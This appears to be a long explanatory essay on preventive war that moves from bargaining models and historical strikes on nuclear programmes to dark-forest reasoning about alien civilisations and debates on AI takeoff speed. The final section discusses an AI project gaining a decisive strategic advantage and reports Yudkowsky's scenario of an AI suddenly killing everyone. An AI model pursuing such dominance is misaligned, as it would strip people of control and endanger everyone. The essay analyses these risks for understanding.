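Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a disputed province. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ if it fought now and p₂ if it fought in any later period. The winner keeps everything forever, and a war costs the declining state c per period. Both states value the next period at δ times the present one, so a steady income of 1 is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

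Fighting now is worth (p₁ − c)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole income, 1, in the current period. After that the rising state makes the offers, and it will give only just enough to prevent a war, which is p₂ − c per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(p₂ − c)/(1 − δ). Fighting is better if

δ(p₁ − p₂) > (1 − δ)(1 − p₁ + c).

The left side is the declining state's loss from being weaker in future, and the right side is the most the rising state can concede now to make up for it. This is Fearon's condition, rearranged and with the cost of war spread over time.

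If p₁ = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the right side is 0.05. If the declining state's chance of victory falls by 0.4 in one period, the left side is 0.36 and it attacks. To prevent this, the rising state would have to hand over 4.1 times that period's whole income at once. If the same fall is spread evenly over ten periods, the first step is 0.04 and the left side is 0.036. The rising state can then keep the peace by giving up 86% of the income in the first period and a slightly smaller share at each later step.

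Here, the speed of the change decides whether war breaks out. A large enough jump leads to war even when both sides fully foresee it.

### How much war destroys

The cost of war matters little in this example. Doubling c to 0.2 raises the right side only from 0.05 to 0.06, because a state that finds war more costly also has to accept worse terms later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers instead, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake and both sides are very patient, the declining state attacks when

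(p₁ − p₂)(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys 20%, the fall has to be more than 0.25. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough, because a probability can't drop by more than 1.

Powell shows that the same mechanism can produce pre-emptive attacks. When striking first improves a state's chances, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the opportunity to strike first. Its position can worsen sharply in a single round of talks, even if neither side acquires a new weapon.

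### Slow shifts and patient states

In Powell's example of preventive war, power shifts once and then does not change again. Krainin (2015) argues that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay.

The earlier example shows how. The declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in ten steps, it makes the offers, and war destroys 20% of the income. No single step comes near 0.25. But after ten periods the rising state will have an 80% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.64 of the income from fighting and won't accept less. At best, the declining state keeps all the income for ten periods and 0.36 of it afterwards. If δ is 0.9, that is worth as much as a steady 0.78 per period, well above the 0.48 it can expect from fighting now. If δ is 0.99, it is worth only 0.42, so peace can't last for all ten periods.

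| Who makes the offers | δ | One fall of 0.4 | Ten falls of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising state | 0.9 | War | Peace |
| Rising state | 0.99 | War | War |
| Declining state | 0.9 | War | Peace |
| Declining state | 0.99 | War | War |

In these examples, slow decline is dangerous if it lasts long enough and the states are patient. Ten good periods do little to compensate a state for later losses if it cares almost as much about the later periods. When the decline starts gently, the declining state may enjoy a few good periods before it fights, which can produce the delay Krainin describes.

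If a period is one year and the rising state makes the offers, the fall needed to trigger an attack is about 5.6 percentage points a year when δ is 0.9 and about half a point when δ is 0.99. In the earlier example from Ou's model, civilisations 50 light-years apart could deter each other only if they discounted the future by less than about 0.7% a year. This creates a difficulty for Liu's forest, because civilisations that patient would also have a reason to attack a neighbour that was overtaking them very slowly.

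### Arming in secret

Economic growth shifts power whether or not anyone intends it to, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. If its rivals could see every such investment, the threat of preventive war would deter the state from investing, and peace would hold. If it can hide the investment, it may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Because they know this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

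Even a small suspicion can be enough to lead to war. In the example with δ = 0.9, suppose the rival is either arming secretly, which would cut the declining state's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.2, or doing nothing. The expected fall is 0.4 times the probability that the rival is arming, so the declining state attacks once that probability passes about 14%, although at that level its suspicion would be wrong about six times out of seven.

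Transparency could therefore prevent both the jump and the war. It also makes the historical record harder to interpret, since some states that expected an attack may, for that reason, never have attempted a jump.

### Germany's fear of Russia

German leaders in 1914 could see Russia's power growing, and it worried them. Russia had approved a large expansion of its army, due for completion in 1917. Fearon argues that Germany and Austria-Hungary had reason to fear this even if Russia never attacked them, because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and threaten Austria-Hungary's stability. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a preventive war, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

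It is less clear how much this fear contributed to the First World War. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so that it would take the blame. Fearon notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. He concludes that the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

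Germany also had a plan for winning quickly. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous*, compared twelve power shifts between 1860 and 1945 and argued that the declining state's military strategy determines whether war follows. War is likely if that state plans to defeat its rival by rapid manoeuvre and unlikely if it expects to wear its rival down. Twelve cases are too few to prove this, but the argument fits the models above, in which a declining state attacks only if it expects to grow weaker and has a good chance of winning now.

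### Why the atomic bomb did not bring a preventive war

No country attacked the United States to stop it from building the atomic bomb, though the bomb should be one of the strongest cases for the theory because it put explosives thousands of years ahead of their old trend. America's enemies did not know how far the project had got, and they were already fighting the United States in an all-out war. A preventive attack needs some time between the warning and the jump, so if a jump is as sudden and secret as Liu imagines, a rival can prevent it only by attacking before there is any sign of it.

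After 1945 the United States had a temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons, which its leaders could expect the Soviet Union to end. The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread and influenced American planning. Its advocates were often cryptic, because striking first went against a powerful American ideal. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars had thought. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the government disowned the speech. In 1954 a military study group raised the possibility of deliberately provoking war with the Soviet Union before it built up a stockpile of hydrogen bombs. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, and that year's national security policy ruled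 out preventive war.

The United States held back partly because its atomic monopoly was unlikely to bring a quick victory. It had only nine bombs in 1946. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war would have continued on the ground, where the Soviet army was well placed to overrun much of Western Europe. The bomb was a jump in explosive energy equal to thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate, but it changed the chance of winning a war much less.

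The expected loss of power was also gradual. One successful Soviet test would not create an arsenal or a fleet of bombers able to reach American cities. The United States did not know how long its monopoly would last. American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. It took place in August 1949, and the United States learned only afterward that its monopoly had ended.

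Politics probably mattered too, though it is hard to say how much. Schweller argues that no declining dominant power that was a democracy has ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger, and that such states have preferred to accommodate the challenger, form defensive alliances or build up their own forces. The claim doesn't extend to democracies in general. Posen (2025), in *Putin's Preventive War*, counts Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as a preventive war, because Israel wanted to act before Egypt absorbed a large supply of new weapons.

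### American plans against China

In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China, a much weaker rival, before it had nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the debate. President Kennedy saw a Chinese nuclear test as potentially the worst event of the decade. His administration asked the Soviet Union about joint action, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air attacks, but it required so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. The CIA looked into dropping teams of Taiwanese saboteurs.

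Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did much to weaken the case for attacking China's nuclear sites. In 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia for the foreseeable future. American forces could strike China, while China could not strike the United States, and its leaders mainly wanted to deter an attack on their own territory. In a second study in April 1964, he warned that raids might miss important sites and would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

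In terms of Fearon's condition, Johnson thought that p₁ − p₂ was small. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014) describes a later Pentagon report, from October 1964, which assumed that China's arsenal would grow quickly and projected that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could mean 100 million American deaths. Krainin's argument gives such long-range forecasts more weight than a calculation that covers only the first few bombs. But the report was an outlier, and the government did not act on it.

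American analysts predicted the date of China's first nuclear test fairly well but got important details wrong. They estimated in July 1963 that China could test a bomb by early 1964, and China did so on 16 October 1964. They had expected the bomb to use plutonium and were startled to find that it used highly enriched uranium. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou, which the United States had photographed but analysts thought could not produce enough. A raid limited to the suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant untouched.

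### Israel's strike on Osirak

In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors monitored it. But Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq would use it to make several bombs. If Israel had stood by, he said, "another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people" (quoted in Fuhrmann, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*).

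Begin's fear was closer to Liu's argument than to Fearon's, since he expected destruction rather than worse terms in a negotiation. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, so Begin also had more evidence of hostility than Liu's civilisations have about each other. Israel could also attack without fighting a war, because most of Iraq's programme depended on one site that a single raid could destroy. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

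Whether the attack worked is still disputed. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, but Iraq pursued other routes to a bomb. Some of its nuclear facilities escaped bombing in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the United States did not know about them. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attacks can push a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, much as Johnson had predicted for China.

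### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann lists many occasions when one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. The table gives ten examples that were not part of an ongoing war. Other cases include American strikes on Iraq in the 1990s, which followed disputes over weapons inspections, and a raid on Israel that Libya hoped to launch in retaliation for the strike on Osirak.

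| Programme | Possible attacker | Date | Attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States | 1963–64 | No |
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 | No |
| China | Soviet Union | 1969 | No |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s | No |
| Iraq | Israel | 1981 | Yes |
| Pakistan | India | 1982–87 | No |
| India | Pakistan | 1984 | No |
| North Korea | South Korea | 1991 | No |
| North Korea | United States | 1994 | No |
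| Syria | Israel | 2007 | Yes |

Even these ten cases exaggerate how often nuclear programmes provoke attacks, because they leave out the many programmes that nobody seriously thought of bombing. But governments may also have considered other attacks and kept their deliberations secret.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), Fuhrmann and Kreps analysed the cases from 1941 to 2000 statistically and found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. Fear of retaliation and international condemnation did not seem to deter them. But Fuhrmann writes that India held back from bombing Pakistan partly because it expected condemnation, and that American officials thought the consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe.

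Fuhrmann and Kreps write in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) that a history of violence between the two states is typically necessary for an attack. They also found that states were much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian governments than democracies. So the prospect of a large gain in power was rarely enough to cause an attack. All the states in the table had or were seeking the same kind of weapon, but their rivals' responses depended heavily on which state it was and how easy it was to attack.

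In the same article, Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. They thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because Iran had never fought Israel directly and had spread its facilities over many sites. Their count is now out of date, because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By then Israel and Iran had fought directly, exchanging strikes in 2024, and the dispersal of Iran's facilities did not prevent the attack. Beyond Nuclear International's *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) discusses the dangers to nuclear facilities in the war that followed in 2026.

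## Does the chance of a jump also count against striking?

Aircraft can bomb a nuclear reactor within hours of receiving the order, so the attacker knows roughly what it will hit. An attack between stars could take centuries to arrive. If the target can leap ahead, as Liu's argument assumes, it may have done so by then.

In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) gives the chance of a jump as one of several reasons a rational civilisation would avoid unprovoked attacks. "MAD" stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

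### Four hundred years out of date

Korhonen treats the galaxy as a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick. If it holds a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours are about 200 light-years apart. Light from the target takes about 200 years to reach the attacker, and the weapon takes at least as long to reach the target, so the attacker's information is at least 400 years old when the strike lands. A million civilisations is a highly optimistic number, and with 100,000 that information would be almost 900 years old.

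The target can keep improving its technology during the flight, while the weapon keeps the technology it was launched with. In Korhonen's worst case, the target sees the weapon coming, works out what it is for and retaliates before suffering any damage.

The chance of a jump is therefore a reason both for and against striking. A neighbour could become dangerous before anyone can check on it, but in that same time it could also become able to survive a strike. In the worked example from Ou's model where strikes succeed 80% of the time, a 30% chance of a jump meant that mutual restraint was no longer an equilibrium. If a target that jumps also survives, strikes succeed only 56% of the time and restraint is an equilibrium again, although striking remains risk-dominant.

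A civilisation might make a jump in weapons and learn to destroy planets without learning to protect its own. Korhonen answers that the target only has to spread out, and that humans will probably need just 100 to 200 years to gain a permanent foothold in space.

The long lag also means that watching for longer adds little risk. Suppose the target jumps at random, once in a thousand years on average. The chance that it jumps during the 400 years before a strike lands is about 33%. If the attacker watches for another 50 years before deciding, the chance rises only to 36%. Striking at once helps most if the target would otherwise jump soon after the strike lands, and nobody 200 light-years away could know that.

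The attacker may also have underestimated the target from the start. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and concludes that a war galleon has nothing to fear. Old technologies often survive as hobbies, and weak signals could even be bait set by a powerful civilisation to identify anyone willing to attack.

### Survivors and witnesses

A strike that leaves survivors gives them a strong reason to retaliate and plenty of time to prepare. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing by 1% a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. At 1%, it would actually take about 1,400 years, and 700 years would require growth of about 2%. Either period is short for an attacker that wants lasting security. The attacker could leave automated sentinels behind to hunt for survivors, but this would require more resources and complicate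 the attack.

Other civilisations, possibly including the target's own colonies, may also see the strike and decide that the attacker is a danger to them. The attacker can't avoid both problems by choosing a target at a different distance. If civilisations are far apart, the target has centuries to develop before the strike lands, but if they are close together, more of them are likely to be watching.

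Korhonen combines these risks in one formula:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no witnesses).

To go unpunished, the attacker has to identify the right targets, hit them hard enough and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no other civilisation able and willing to punish the attack. If the attacker is 95% certain of each of these four conditions, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 0.185. At 90% certainty, it is 0.34.

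The percentages are only illustrations, and multiplying them assumes that the four conditions are independent. A jump by the target could easily make several of them fail at once. At the extreme, if they all fail together or not at all and each is 95% certain, the chance of punishment is only 5%. The formula also counts every failure as a punishment, although some survivors might prefer to stay hidden.

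Whether an 18.5% chance of punishment would deter an attacker depends on how severe the punishment is and how dangerous it is to wait. Drawing on debates about nuclear deterrence, Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of a civilisation may be enough. But if punishment would destroy a tenth of the attacker's civilisation, the expected loss from striking is only 1.85% of that civilisation. Waiting is then worse if the chance that its neighbour will exterminate it is above 1.85%. If punishment would mean extinction, that threshold rises to 18.5%.

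The punishment could well be severe for a civilisation confined to one planet. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half the estimated yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

### Why has nobody attacked already?

*Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) replies to the Hobbesian trap that Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis described. It argues that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen. A neighbour within a given short distance is about a thousand times more likely in a galaxy with a million civilisations than in one with a thousand.

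If there are so many civilizations, some of them could presumably have destroyed humanity, but none has. Some mechanism may therefore prevent attacks, and it may restrain the newly discovered neighbour too. If both sides reason this way, neither expects the other to attack, and they avoid the trap.

The argument leaves the mechanism open. Andrews, in *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, reports two of Jebari's suggestions. A galactic empire might keep the peace by making it extremely dangerous to strike first, or attacking across interstellar distances might be so difficult that a first strike would probably fail.

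Earth may be safe only because nobody has noticed it yet, and that safety would end once someone did. Humans have been sending out radio signals for little more than a century, so a civilisation 200 light-years away can't have heard them. Korhonen points out that others might have found Earth much earlier by searching for planets with life, but then it is hard to explain why humanity is still here.

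Humanity's own survival is also weaker evidence than it seems that civilisations rarely destroy each other. Even if most are destroyed, any civilisation that can consider the question has survived. A living neighbour is better evidence, because humans might have found its ruins instead.

### Allowing for unseen parties

Dam calculates how much an unseen party could matter. In Dam's model, a civilisation wants to survive for as long as possible and has located one rival. It can strike the rival, collaborate with it or do neither, but can never be certain it has found everyone nearby. An unseen party might attack the civilisation, help it or strike the rival, and its response might depend on what the civilisation chooses.

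Even knowing that the rival will attack does not settle whether to strike. Suppose the rival attacks in every time step of the model after the first, and each attack has a 99% chance of ending the civilisation. The civilisation's own strikes succeed 90% of the time, and it has a 10% chance of perishing from other causes in each step. Over three steps, the civilisation will be alive at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking is better by 0.722 of a step.

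Now add an unseen party that destroys the rival whatever happens, then protects the civilisation if it held back and attacks it if it struck. Holding back can now be better by almost 0.9 of a step. Let w be the probability that an unseen party acts. Striking is sure to have the higher expected value only if the possible loss, 0.9w, is no greater than the gain, 0.722(1 − w). This requires

w ≤ 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) ≈ 0.445.

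In general, the limit is

m / (m + a(n − 1)),

where m is the advantage of the better choice when no unseen party acts, a is the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and n is the number of later steps. Dam proves that m is always smaller than a(n − 1), which keeps the limit below one half. A case for striking that rests only on facts about the located rival therefore fails once an unseen party has an even chance of acting. The exception is a civilisation that knows every other choice would destroy it.

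Over two hundred later steps, the tolerated probability falls to 0.039. Background risk limits the civilisation's gain from striking to about 7.3 steps, while a sufficiently powerful helper could give it up to 179. The steep fall therefore depends on the possibility of extremely generous help. If unseen parties never help, the tolerated probability barely changes, from 0.471 over two later steps to 0.474 over two hundred.

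The limit also depends on distance. Over six later steps, it is 0.398 if an unseen party's reply can arrive in the first step, and 0.768 if no reply can arrive before the fifth.

If the probability is over the limit, at least one belief about unseen parties that is consistent with it favours a choice other than striking. A civilisation could still prefer to strike if it had good reason to think that nobody would reward its restraint.

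The same limit applies to arguments for restraint, and Dam writes that the results "recommend no course". An unseen party can even make striking safer. In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation has a rival that was never going to attack it. Striking reveals the civilisation to a weak attacker, which attacks it at once. A strong attacker then expects to find less to destroy and uses its only attack elsewhere. The civilisation can expect 4.87 steps out of seven if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

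Dam's model contains no technological jumps, but it shows that Liu's argument applies caution selectively. A civilisation that strikes because it can't rule out a jump also can't rule out that others will see the strike, so it needs to estimate the chance of both.

### How dark is the forest?

These arguments depend on powerful civilisations being able to stay hidden, which Smith doubts. Space is fairly transparent, so a good enough telescope might reveal large structures or machines that give off a lot of energy. Probes could look where telescopes fail. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *dark forest theories* argues that an advanced civilisation could send self-replicating probes to every star in its galaxy using a trivial share of its resources.

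Smith adds that if the strongest civilisations can see everyone, they can also kill everyone, yet humans have survived while making little effort to hide. The strongest may be hiding too, by not building anything large enough to notice, but then it is unclear which civilisations would exterminate the others.

Good visibility would weaken Liu's case for an early strike, because a strong civilisation could watch its neighbours grow and would be less likely to miss the start of a jump. It would still see the jump late, because light takes time to travel between them. Good visibility would also weaken Korhonen's and Dam's objections, since an attacker that could see most of its neighbourhood would have fewer unseen witnesses to fear.

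### When the attacker has little to fear

A very strong attacker might reasonably ignore most of these dangers. Korhonen accepts that some civilisations may be practically invulnerable, but argues that they gain no security by destroying a species that can never threaten them. Liu's defenders can reply that a technological explosion could turn a harmless species into a threat.

In the second simulation in *Dark Forest Theory*, the strong often attacked the weak, but witnesses reduced the violence. When every strike had a 60% chance of exposing the attacker to everyone else, peaceful civilisations still struck first against a median of 14% of those they found, down from 36% in the main setting.

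Waiting is also risky for an attacker, as Korhonen concedes, because every year gives the target more time to arm and spread out. At the current pace of human technology, a hostile civilisation would have to attack Earth this century, probably from within about 100 light-years. After that, humans would have a sizeable presence in space and be building their first interstellar craft. American advocates of preventive war made the same argument for striking before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal. The argument requires only steady technological growth.

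Kuusela and Roy found attacks by reluctant civilisations, which also suggests that waiting can be dangerous. But attacks in their simulation arrive instantly and completely destroy any weaker target. They acknowledge that this is a special case. It leaves out the delay and the survivors on which much of Korhonen's argument depends.

Some attackers would not care about any of this. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist, described to Andrews a "nightmare scenario" in which a civilisation decides to destroy every planet where it finds life or technology. Fear of retaliation might not stop such a civilisation, but destroying a different, weaker neighbour would not remove the threat it poses.

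An attacker strong enough to ignore retaliation may also have a better option than striking early. It could station armed probes near its neighbour, much like Korhonen's sentinels but before any attack. The probes could detect the start of a jump within hours and respond immediately, instead of relying on a decision made centuries earlier. This would fail if the neighbour found and disabled the probes, or if the jump was too fast even for a weapon already in place.

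## What do fast and slow takeoff mean in the debate about AI?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humans. People call it fast or slow based on how long it takes and how smooth it is, although a short takeoff can also be smooth, and a long one can include sudden jumps. In a fast takeoff, the leading company or state might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, before anyone could respond. A slow takeoff would give rivals more warning, but perhaps only a few years.

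### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that a machine far better than humans at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes his conclusion that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The term now usually means AI progress that reinforces itself because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

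"Unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the research runs short of something it needs.

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea on a blog. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might improve itself from a modest level to far beyond human ability within weeks or hours, leaving the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which different groups make and share, so the whole economy would speed up together. Even so, he thought the world economy might one day double every month or faster. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this less likely now, since machine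 learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their length in *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom expressed the speed as

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a system puts its own intelligence into the work, optimisation power rises as it improves. With constant recalcitrance, its intelligence then grows exponentially.

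But recalcitrance may rise too. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) considers a version in which optimization power and recalcitrance both increase in proportion to intelligence. The two cancel out, so the system improves by the same amount each year and there is no intelligence explosion. Bostrom's formula therefore does not settle the main question of how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

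### Christiano's test

Christiano took Hanson's side in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and as fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

Suppose world output starts at 100. In a slow takeoff, it might reach 200 after four years and 400 a year later. In a fast takeoff, it might grow at its 2000–2019 average rate for four years, reaching 116, and then double to 232 in the fifth.

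Even the slow path would be far faster than any growth the world as a whole has seen. Doubling output in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about five times the average for 2000 to 2019 and much faster than China's catch-up growth. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises part of Christiano's case, notes that his version of a continuous takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream view predicts. In Bostrom's terms, it would probably count as moderate.

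According to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the word "slow" leads people to confuse how smooth a takeoff is with how soon AI will arrive, and "smooth" and "sharp" would be better terms. In the example above, the slow path has higher output in every year, so someone living through it would see more change sooner. Yudkowsky objects that this comparison assumes superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, when people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later.

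Christiano's test is mainly about how much warning there would be. If world output doubled in one year straight after growing at its 2000–2019 rate, it would be about 18 years ahead of its trend. If a four-year doubling came first, the same one-year doubling would put output only three years ahead of the new trend. The four-year doubling would already have put output about 15 years ahead of the old trend, but governments and rivals would have had four years to notice.

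World output may be a poor measure of takeoff, however. Yudkowsky expects it to grow by perhaps 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, because regulation and slow adoption limit the economic effect of earlier systems. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour adds little to output if approval still takes months. An AI could also gain a decisive advantage through hacking or weapons research before output had grown much, just as Japan's army grew faster than its economy before 1904.

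### What humans and chimpanzees show

Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and fairly recent common ancestors, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors and gone to the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in ability. Natural selection shaped early humans for tasks such as making stone tools and outwitting each other, but the same brains could also do nuclear physics. An AI project might stumble on a similar change.

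Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability, and that a trait can change abruptly as a side effect of optimising for something else. AI developers do want their systems to be useful, so he expects them to find partial versions of any useful ability early and sell them.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky answered that the comparison shows what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. If a few genetic changes to a chimpanzee-like brain can open up so many new abilities at once, a few changes to an AI might too. Christiano's reply gives a reason to expect useful intermediate systems, but it can't show that they exist at every step. The comparison is also a single case, and the supposedly sudden rise of humans still took tens of thousands of years, so the comparison is better evidence for how large a jump could be than for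 how quickly one would happen.

### Missing insights

A fast takeoff could also happen if general intelligence depends on one or two key insights, so that AI systems remain limited until someone finds the last one. Yudkowsky's examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor. The brothers' prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the final machine. The reactor was nearly complete an hour before it reached the critical point, but it produced almost no power.

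Christiano thinks such cases are rare because it is usually easier to build a worse version first, and that version usually has almost as much impact. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception. The AI Impacts survey of past technologies broadly supports his view that sharp breaks are rare, though it also shows that they happen. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

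Yudkowsky doesn't deny that every breakthrough has precursors, but he thinks they may give no useful warning at the time. A system with 95% of the right ideas might have far less than 95% of the effect, and its developers might not realise how close they were to a breakthrough.

### Competition and small improvements

Christiano's other main argument is economic. Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to build an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, someone should have found it worthwhile to raise $5 billion for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, since it would bring in enormous profits in the meantime. If many companies are looking for such opportunities, they should build these intermediate AIs before any one company can jump straight to a far more powerful one. Hanson's picture of many small improvements also suggests that no group would leave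 the others far behind, because none would hold enough of the improvements.

Yudkowsky replies that business history often looks different. No earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. Regulation might also prevent companies from selling the weaker system, leaving little profit to attract investors.

Competition fills a gap only if the intermediate steps are useful and other groups know that they are possible. The secret atomic bomb project met neither condition. AI companies have had strong commercial reasons to release intermediate systems, so Christiano's argument seems stronger for most of AI's development. It is weaker for a company that uses its best AI only for its own research, because rivals can't buy or study that AI.

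### Near the critical point

Christiano also expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the average number of new neutrons each neutron causes makes an enormous difference. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons, an average of 0.999 leaves practically none after 10,000 generations, while an average of 1.001 gives about 22 million.

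But the time this takes depends on the length of a generation. Ten thousand generations take ten seconds if each lasts a millisecond, but 2,500 years if each lasts three months. So a small change can determine whether growth continues, even if the growth is slow. For AI, the speed depends on how much each generation of systems improves the next and how long each generation takes.

### The returns to research effort

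Researchers have recently tried to calculate this with models. In the simplest case, AI systems have fully automated AI research and the supply of chips stays fixed. If software then becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems doing research.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how large this workforce might be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes future AI systems that work at expert level and cost no more to run than today's.

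Adding researchers speeds up progress, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance between these two effects. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, and if r is 0.5, only about 1.4 times.

To see what this implies, suppose that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Each doubling of software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so the time needed changes by a factor of

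2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
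| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

Progress speeds up when r is above 1, because each doubling of effort more than doubles the software level. When r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work, so full automation alone is not enough for an explosion.

Drawing on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The estimates are highly uncertain, with 90% intervals that extend below 1 for two of the areas and run from 0.38 to 2.7 at the widest. The data also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

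Chan and colleagues use averages from the same work to calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

That timetable depends not only on r but also on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The averages imply that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, since people working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. If it made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the speed-up would take nearly four years. An explosion would still follow either way, but the difference between 17 months and four years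 could matter a great deal to a rival trying to respond.

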